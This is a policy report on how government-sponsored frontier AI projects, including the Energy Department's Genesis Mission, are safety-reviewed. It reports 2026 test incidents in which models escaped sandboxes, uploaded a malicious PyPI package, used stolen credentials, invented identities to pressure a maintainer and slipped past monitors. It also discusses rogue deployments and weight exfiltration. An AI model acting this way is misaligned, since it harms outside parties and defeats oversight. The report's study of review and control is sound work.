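# Safety review of government-sponsored frontier AI projects

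## What a safety review is and what a reviewer needs

In a safety review of an AI project, someone other than the builders judges whether the work may continue and on what terms. The state reviews most dangerous technologies through public agencies that license reactors, approve drugs and certify aircraft. But governments now also sponsor AI projects. They buy highly capable systems and fund, direct and in some cases run their development, so reviewing these projects depends partly on whether a government can check its own work.

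A state that worries about a private company's model can test it or restrict its use. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models, though CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not released the text. But when the state is the main customer or the developer, as in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to build AI for science, the official who wants the project finished and the official whose job is to find fault with it may answer to the same person.

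In Washington, the officials who test AI models already work closely with those who set technology policy. The government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), described a request that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*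 (2026) added that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Reporting to the White House need not change any test results, but it means that the people who receive bad news about a model also shape the President's technology policy.

### What a review has to cover

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. It uses capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk. Under this definition, a model can drop out of the category without changing, because the state of the art advances. The paper is about companies, but it says in a footnote that a developer could be a government.

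*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The reviewer of a single project can do little about the labour market but can do more about malicious use. People may use a model to mount cyberattacks or to get help with a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such a weapon. In a state project, insiders may also misuse the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. It recommends that the project's leaders plan for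 "internal power grabs" as well as foreign threats.

Malfunctions range from ordinary accidents in use, such as faulty code or false medical information, to loss of control, in which a system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot easily regain control. A trained model can also be stolen. Anyone who copies its weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of, has the model without paying to train it. A government project may well protect weights better than a company would. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping weights from well-resourced states may be impossible without government help.

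### The test incidents of 2026

Some of these risks materialised during safety testing in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

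The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Testers had set it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They told it in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. During the exercise, the model found a fictional company's instructions to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. To open an account it needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider and uploaded the package. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to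 get further into its infrastructure.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the setting was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stood down only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's first account of its own model had been too lenient, and Anthropic itself corrected that account. By then it had signed an agreement for an independent investigation, but the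 investigators had not yet reported.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British state body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The episode is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. It is better evidence about how public bodies manage risk, because AISI had once judged open internet access acceptable and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly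 enough as the models improved. It planned to bring in METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, for an outside review.

### Evaluation, audit, review and oversight

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and a government can easily point to one when asked for another. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, illustrates the differences.

An evaluation is a technical test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, METR (2026) has estimated the "time horizon" of Opus 4.6 on software tasks, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. That estimate alone is not enough to decide whether Anthropic should keep using the model.

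An audit checks claims and practices against evidence and a standard. Brundage and colleagues say this requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". If Anthropic stated that it monitors every internal use of Opus 4.6, an auditor would check the logs and configuration files, talk to staff, and report whether the statement was true and whether the monitoring met the relevant standard.

A reviewer weighs such material and reaches a judgement. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6 resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In March 2026 METR published an external review of that report, drawing on an unredacted copy, other non-public evidence and its own time-horizon measurements. METR gave an expert opinion on the company's argument. A full safety review would end in a decision to carry on, stop,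 or carry on under conditions, such as barring the model from touching the code that trains its successor.

Oversight is the continuing supervision of the organisation behind the model. Over years, it produces a record of what went wrong, who decided what, and whether the developer kept to earlier conditions. Supervision needs to continue because a developer may discover an incident after a review, as Anthropic did with the fourth of its incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, so METR's reviewers could not have considered it in March. A body with oversight of the company would have had reason to reopen the matter in August.

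### The four conditions

Whatever its title, a body that is to review a project needs independence, access, competence and authority to stop the work.

A reviewer is independent when the sponsor does not control its appointment, removal, budget or reporting line. Without that protection, reviewers learn which findings endanger their jobs and begin to soften them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Current practice falls short of that standard even between private parties. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions, but a veto can also influence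 what reviewers choose to write in the first place.

Access is the legal and practical ability to see a project's models, records, sites and staff, including classified ones. A reviewer without it ends up judging the sponsor's description instead of the project itself. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. In the same month, the company gave METR researchers far broader access, of the kind its own employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

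A reviewer needs the competence to test a model and judge its developers' claims, and that competence has become harder to find. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an unskilled reviewer may pass a model that behaves well only during tests. Specialists also miss things. When Anthropic tried a new set of automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitors missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

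Authority to stop is the legal power to halt or forbid a step. Only some American nuclear safety bodies have it. Without it, a reviewer can put a correct objection on record and the work may still continue. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts for her hypothetical AGI project. Congress would empower the board to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions.

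A review that lacks one of these four cannot make up for it with strength in the other three. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The assessors were skilled and well informed, and the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. But any company could have withdrawn silently partway through, and METR could not order the companies to do anything. METR's independence was also limited. It acknowledged that the need for good working relations had influenced how hard it contested redactions.

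A reviewer with the power to demand information also needs to know which projects exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which regulators could request code, data and weights. They would first have to know whom to investigate, and a system used only inside the organization that built it gives them no sign that it exists. Staff in a safety office inside the sponsoring agency might know about the project, have the expertise and every clearance needed to review it, and have the right to halt a training run, but still hesitate to use that right if the project's director can dismiss them.

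Publicity can partly make up for a reviewer's lack of authority over a commercial developer, since a company that ignores a damning public report can lose customers and investors. It helps much less with a classified project, because the reviewer may not be free to publish and the sponsor has no customers to lose.

### When the review takes place

Even a body that meets all four conditions can review a system too late. Product regulation usually starts when something goes on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that this timing leaves a gap around internal deployment, the use of a system only within the organisation that built it. Developers often run models in-house with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let the models change code or launch training runs. By contrast, nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial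 protocols before they test on people.

A frontier model can be dangerous before it is released. METR concluded from its 2026 exercise that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them highly robust against countermeasures. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its weights to outside hardware or manipulate its overseers even during training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models to both regulators and the public.

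The problem is worse for a government project, because a model that a state builds for intelligence analysis or weapons research might never be released, and a review tied to release would then never happen. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leadership at fixed intervals, at each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance. When she wrote in 2025, the second trigger had precedents in companies' own safety frameworks: OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The technical staff would be the first to see a dangerous capability, and the scheme depends on their willingness to report it, so she also proposes a protected channel for dissent and stronger legal protection for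 whistleblowers.

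## When an AI project is the government's: funder, operator, customer or owner

A government can take part in an AI project in four ways. As a funder, it pays others to do research or build a system. As an operator, it does the work itself, with its own staff or through a contractor that manages a government laboratory. As a customer, it buys a model, or access to one, from a company. As an owner, it holds some or all of a company's shares. A government may have several of these roles at once, and each involves different reviewers.

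| Relation | Who decides what to build | Who usually holds the model | Reviewers with a way in | Reviewers usually left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The recipient, within the terms of the grant or contract | The recipient | The funding agency, its inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Technical testers, unless the agreement provides for them |
| Operator | The agency | The agency or its laboratory | The agency's safety staff and inspector general, GAO, committees of Congress | Regulators of companies; private assessors without an invitation |
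| Customer | The company | The company, sometimes with a copy on government machines | The buyer's testers; assessors whom the company invites | The buyer's testers, while training is under way |
| Owner | The company's managers, under a board that shareholders elect | The company | Directors and financial auditors | Nobody by law, but government regulators now work for a shareholder |

A funder has the most influence before it signs the agreement. Afterwards it can withhold the next payment, but the recipient usually keeps the model and may carry on without the money. Public funding also gives two kinds of auditor a reason to examine the project. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate US agencies from within, and GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, can both trace federal money to the people who spend it. They mostly check whether the recipient delivered what the agency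 paid for, so a recipient could satisfy them and still build something dangerous.

An agency that operates a project controls nearly everything, including the model weights. An outside assessor such as METR can review the project only if the agency invites it and, for secret work, clears its staff. An agency that is only a customer has much less control. Its testers can reject a model for a particular task, but by then the company has trained the model and can go on using it or sell it to someone else.

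An owner with a large enough stake can choose directors. A small stake may give the government no say in the company, but it still affects the government's other roles. When OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that the idea raised questions about regulatory conflicts. If government testers found a serious flaw just before a release, another part of the same government could lose money from the delay.

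### Hard cases

An army that buys the same model as everyone else is a customer. The company would have trained the model anyway, so the army's project is its use of the model. In a safety review, the company therefore answers for the training and the army for the use. The contract may add a further check by letting the company forbid some uses. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the customer has such terms removed, the company loses its say over those uses, even though the model hasn't changed.

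A national laboratory that trains a scientific model on a company's chips is an operator if it chooses the data, starts the training run and keeps the weights. The location of the machines matters much more than who made the chips. If the laboratory rents computing power in a company's data centre, the company's engineers may also be able to interrupt the run or reach the weights, and a reviewer with full rights inside the laboratory may have none in the data centre.

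The government can also control things a developer depends on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. A stake in Intel does not let the government see the models that Intel's customers train. Control of a site gives it more power. A government that leased land and power to a data centre could shut down a training run overnight while knowing too little about the model to judge whether it should. Neither kind of control makes the AI project the government's own, although either could help bring it under government direction.

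### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The hardest case is a company that the government compels to work for it. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to mobilise civilian industry. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, says the law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention, and that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries.

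The Act has already given the government a limited role in reviewing AI. Title VII lets the President demand information, and President Biden used that power in an executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on their training and the results of adversarial tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of that reporting in January 2024. The reporting requirement gave officials a right to information about a model but no power to halt its training.

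*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the President compel companies in two ways. He can put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do routinely. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

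In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up its two restrictions, and in February he threatened to use the Act against the company. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made. One was for the existing model without the contractual limits. The government's lawyers would have argued that this changed only the terms of sale and not the product, while Anthropic would have answered that the limits were part of what it sold. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

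The government could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour. That looks much more like a demand for a new product, and the Commerce Department's rules by default let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government could have replied that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the situation with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The government would have had a stronger statute this time, but forced retraining raises an unsettled free speech question, because a company's training choices may count as expression.

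Under the first demand, the government would have remained a customer, but one that Anthropic could not refuse. Under the second, officials would have decided what to build, while Anthropic still held the model and did the work. Neither demand would have brought in a safety reviewer. Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and asked a court for an urgent order. The judge would have decided whether the Act allowed the demand, but nobody in the process was responsible for assessing whether the retrained model was safe.

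No court had to rule. The national security law publication Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. The Act's powers to compel may since have changed, because Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still awarding money under the Act in October, but those awards do not show whether the powers to compel were still in force.

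### Proposals for a national AGI project

Some proposals would have the government lead the whole effort. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority, and asked for AI supplies to receive the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Companies would have done much of the building, with the government as funder and customer, despite the comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project. The recommendation did not provide for safety review.

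Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, published a far more detailed analysis, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The project's goal would be superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all tasks. Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that if one department were to oversee the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists doubted that the government could run it well day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want the department to supervise the project and monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while companies do most of the technical work. Cost is another reason they give for involving companies. They put the largest cloud companies' expected spending on infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion, almost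 a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Private investors would keep funding the capabilities and earn a return from models that were safe to sell, while the government would pay for the security, control and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

Under their plan, several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control, would have to approve the riskiest training runs. A full-time "ombudsman" for AI control, with deep technical expertise, would have some authority over development and deployment. The oversight team would talk to researchers directly, because government officials had complained that AI companies' policy staff filtered the information that reached them. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and would be protected when they did. The project would also need to be able to halt after a serious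 security breach, or if there were signs that people could not control the system or that oversight was failing.

Of the four conditions, this proposal is strong on access and competence but weak on independence. The ombudsman would report to the project's leaders, who might miss their timetable because of a warning, and the people who approve training runs would themselves represent parts of the project. Harris and Harris themselves predict that leaders in a race will be tempted by superficial fixes. They don't specify how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, or which official would order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse is more definite about who would order a halt, proposing a board of experts with powers from Congress.

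In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. Both cost about 0.4% of US output a year, equivalent to around $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public. They argue that a secret, military AGI project would concentrate power and destroy public trust, and they point to nuclear power, which lost public support despite causing few deaths in the United States. Their programme would spread AI through schools, health care and small businesses, and fund safety research and rigorous testing. They name no body to review the programme itself. Openness would help outsiders find faults, but Apollo shows the limits of this. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA appointed the board that investigated it, and the standing safety panel that Congress then created could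 only advise.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object to racing at all. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They rate a US national project as low in risk from misuse but high in risk from loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They accept that centralisation would make safeguards easier to put in place, but they ask what safety plan would let such a project notice that its strategy had become too dangerous. None of the three proposals makes anyone outside the project responsible for noticing this.

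### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, then researchers at Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that a single government takeover of the AI industry was unlikely. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Several leading laboratories belonged to companies worth over $1 trillion each, which had built their long-term plans around frontier models. A takeover would bring years of legal and political resistance. They instead expected "soft nationalization", in which officials would gain control gradually, through whatever partial measures their security concerns seemed to require, and nationalise outright only as a last resort.

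One paper describes thirteen groups of policy levers. Officials might monitor a laboratory's daily work, limit large training runs, vet customers, direct the use of computing power, restrict what researchers publish or where they work next, or buy shares. Each group ranges from ordinary regulation to something close to full control. Even in the paper's most drastic scenario, set in 2035, the government takes over only one company, a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and restricts similar research elsewhere by law. The argument depends on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. A government could decide how a company handles cyber weapons and foreign customers while leaving its consumer products alone, and might then gain little from owning it.

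Cheng and Katzke accept that a government convinced superintelligence was close might push aside shareholders and legal difficulties, as governments do in wars. They think it more likely that government involvement would grow over two to five years, with officials trying many of the partial levers before anyone attempted a takeover.

### The national-project idea in 2026

Events in 2026 have mostly fitted their account better than the Commission's. After the threat to Anthropic, the President signed an order on 2 June that asked companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. In September the White House announced an accord with the industry, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Vice President had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By October, officials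 were applying the testing framework, which was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. None of these steps created a national AGI project.

Officials were still invoking the Manhattan Project in February 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are leading policy astray, but she finds one useful: an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that could eventually harm millions. A national project could give that decision to an official instead of an executive and still not require anyone else's agreement.

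Ownership came up sooner than Cheng and Katzke's theory would suggest, and jobs and the distribution of wealth drove the debate at least as much as security. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund, with voting rights and seats on their boards. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

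Others want to go further. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright seizure in October and insisted in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that he did not mean a rescue for the owners. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both full ownership and equity stakes, arguing that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. His argument is about competition, but it also bears on safety, because an official who has backed one company's approach has a reason to discount evidence against it. Public directors under Sanders's bill could ask managers awkward questions, but they would also represent a fund that earns more when the company does.

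### Why gradual control has no starting point for review

When Congress creates an agency or buys a company, it can name a reviewer in the same law and forbid work to begin until that reviewer agrees. When the government gains control gradually, there is no single moment at which to require such a review. Suppose a company signs a defence contract, then accepts government security officers on its premises, then builds a data centre on federal land, then transfers 5% of its shares to the government. By the end the government may be able to steer the company's research, but a different office arranged each step under a different law, and none of them had to judge whether the project as a whole was safe.

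Congress could avoid the problem by tying review to the model instead of to the project's legal status. Hastings-Woodhouse's compute and capability triggers would apply no matter who owned the company. Congress could also require a review once officials gain the power to direct training or block a release, however they gain it. But someone would have to track every way officials can gain that power, and some leave little trace. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act but never issued a formal order under it. If Anthropic had given in, the government would have changed the terms on which the military used a frontier model without an order that anyone could review.

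## The Genesis Mission and its founding order

The Genesis Mission is the US government's programme to use AI in science. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order did not name a safety reviewer, which left the Department of Energy to check a programme that it runs itself.

The department's 17 national laboratories operate the Mission's computers and build many of its models. The department also funds universities and companies to build others, and its researchers use commercial models.

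### What the department is building

Section 3 of the order directs the Energy Secretary to set up the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing and scientific data. Researchers will use it to train scientific foundation models. These large models learn from broad data in one field, such as materials or fusion, and scientists then adapt them to particular problems. The platform will also run AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

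The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026) outlines a March 2026 demonstration of such a system by a team that works on particle accelerators. A scientist asks a question and the software finds relevant documents. A language model uses them to write a plan, then calls simulation programs to test it. The cycle repeats under human oversight. In an AI-directed laboratory, robots run real experiments instead of simulations, and the model uses each result to choose the next experiment. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes plans for such laboratories that scientists could run from anywhere in the country.

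By the Mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy had launched 297 research projects at 369 institutions, covering 33 scientific challenges, according to the latest totals in its fact sheet *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Twenty federal agencies were taking part, and the department's partners had committed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. In October, the department announced 12 of its larger awards, worth $159 million together, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Larger awards pay $6 million to $15 million each over three years, while smaller ones pay at most $750,000 over nine months. The $5 billion the White House announced in July covers commitments by more than 15 agencies. These totals can't be added together because they overlap and some include donated computing.

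The order also set a fast timetable, giving the department 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that national security and industrial competition, rather than the needs of scientists, set the Mission's priorities and time horizons. A safety reviewer who asked for a delay would face the same pressures.

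### What the order requires

Section 2 makes the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the Mission within his department. He may hand daily operations to a senior political appointee. Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, is the Mission's director. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership". He coordinates the other agencies, issues guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives, and reviews the Secretary's list of challenges. Senior CAISI officials would also report to him after their planned move to the White House.

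The strictest requirements in the order concern security. Section 3 requires the Secretary to follow rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity when running the platform. Under section 5 he must also vet outside users to "the highest standards" and make them comply with export controls. These measures reduce the risk that someone will steal a model's weights or misuse the platform from outside. They offer much less protection against a model that behaves dangerously while an approved scientist uses it on a secure machine.

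One provision that comes closer to addressing safety gave the Secretary 240 days to survey the robotic laboratories that AI could direct, along with the "technical and operational standards needed". Such standards might limit what an AI system can do in a laboratory without a person's approval, but the order does not specify their content.

Section 6 requires an annual report on six subjects:

- the platform's operational status and capabilities
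- progress in connecting the laboratories and other research partners
- users and their training
- research results
- partnerships with the private sector
- any further powers or support that the Mission needs

None of these is a safety assessment. The Secretary could mention an accident under the first heading or ask for new safety powers under the last, but he could also submit a complete report without disclosing that a model had failed a safety test.

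The report goes to the President through Kratsios and the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Kratsios would therefore learn of any problem before the President did, and the problem would reflect badly on the programme he leads. The budget director has less at stake and can influence the Mission's funding, but the budget office does not test AI models. The order does not require anyone to send the report to Congress or publish it, although congressional auditors and the department's inspector general keep their usual powers. Section 7 includes a standard clause saying that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider who thought the department was neglecting its vetting duties could not sue under the order to make it comply.

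### The safety teams inside the model consortium

Congress funded this work before Trump signed the order. Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), gave the department $150 million to use by 30 September 2026. The Secretary had to prepare the laboratories' data for AI and start "seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". The section does not define "self-improving" or require a safety review.

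The Department of Energy set up the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, as part of a package of more than $320 million that it announced in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). ModCon's self-improvement team, led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has written a program called APEIRON that monitors a scientific model in use. When the model's predictions drift away from new measurements, the program triggers further training on the new data and then keeps checking performance. This training may make the model better at predicting the intensity of a pulse, but it does not teach the model to design AI. The work is therefore more modest than what self-improvement usually means in debates about AI safety, where an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then helps to build a better one.

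It still makes review harder, because a model approved in April may have changed by June. The reviewer would have to either limit how much a model could change before it needed a new review, or repeat the review after every large update.

Two other ModCon teams do work that resembles parts of a safety review. The evaluation team, led by Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, develops tests of whether models are robust, reproducible and scientifically valid. Its software checks for anomalous answers and results that break known constraints, and the team plans to have human specialists review the findings.

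The safety team, led by Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses AI agents to examine other models. The first agent compiles a dossier from a model's source code, training method, weights and sample outputs. Other agents then estimate how uncertain the model's predictions are, help explain its behaviour, and attack it to find weaknesses. The model's developers can run these agents on a laptop, or automatically whenever they change their code, and they get a report with suggested actions.

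Few outside reviewers would probably get better access than this. But the builders run the tools and receive the report, and they are apparently free to ignore its suggestions. Wild and Hodas also jointly lead the larger group that includes both teams and describes itself as the Mission's "crosscutting AI dev team". They may well know more about the models' faults than anyone else in the department, but much of their job is to help people build the models.

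The consortium has published very little about what these teams have found. Its April presentation and a later one, the Department of Energy's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026), describe the teams and their tools but give no safety results for any model. By April the consortium had collected more than 330 model and agent cards, which are short descriptions of what a system does and how people should use it. The card template, on the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page, includes limitations and safety considerations. A card can warn users about a known problem, but it does not replace independent testing.

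Department of Energy slides from March 2026 describe a "go/no go" decision about six months into each smaller project. Officials decide whether the approach is on course to produce a transformative scientific capability, which determines whether the team may compete for a larger award. They could also require a satisfactory safety evaluation at that point and bar teams that fail it from the larger award.

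### How close Genesis comes to frontier AI

Most Genesis models are not frontier AI, because they are not general-purpose. ModCon's 16 original model teams mostly work on single fields such as combustion, magnetic fusion, nuclear power and the electricity grid. The think tank IFP concluded in 2026 that ready-made language models would not be enough for the Mission's challenges, many of which would need their own models. A combustion model cannot write malicious software and is more likely to cause harm by giving a wrong answer that an engineer trusts. The laboratories' scientists are well placed to catch such errors.

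IFP also doubts that the department can compete with industry on computing power, because companies have invested more than $100 billion in new AI data centres. The Mission gets its most capable general models from those companies instead. OpenAI and Anthropic are among at least 24 organisations that have signed memoranda of understanding with the department. ModCon publishes add-on skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its data-preparation tools also work with OpenAI's Codex. The department decides which instruments, data and computers to connect these models to.

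Those connections matter more as agents do more of the work. ModCon is building a common framework meant to run thousands of language models and agents at once. In one demonstration, the framework processed 1.4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in 35 minutes on 2,048 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer. The demonstration used Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, so the model was well behind the frontier by April 2026. But a laboratory could presumably run a much stronger model in the same framework.

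In the test incidents of 2026, agents did damage after testers had left open or allowed a connection to the real internet. Genesis agents will need connections to supercomputers and laboratory equipment to do their jobs. The White House also wants agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. A serious mistake by one of these agents could have consequences well beyond a computer network.

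Biological design is the other area of concern. The October awards include a University of Washington project to design enzymes and a University of California San Diego project to expand a database of RNA structures. The RNA project is meant to lead to hardier crops and useful microbes. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025) describes another project, OPAL, which combines robots, AI agents and models to speed up biotechnology. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working with the Department of War on a computing environment called the Digital Biosecurity Forge. Skinner, writing for the research and innovation group SSTI, put its funding at $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027.

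None of this work needs a frontier model. A specialised model might still help someone design a harmful protein. If Congress required reviews only for general-purpose models above a certain level of capability, it would miss some of the Genesis projects that most need review.

### Unfinished biological rules and the department's own controls

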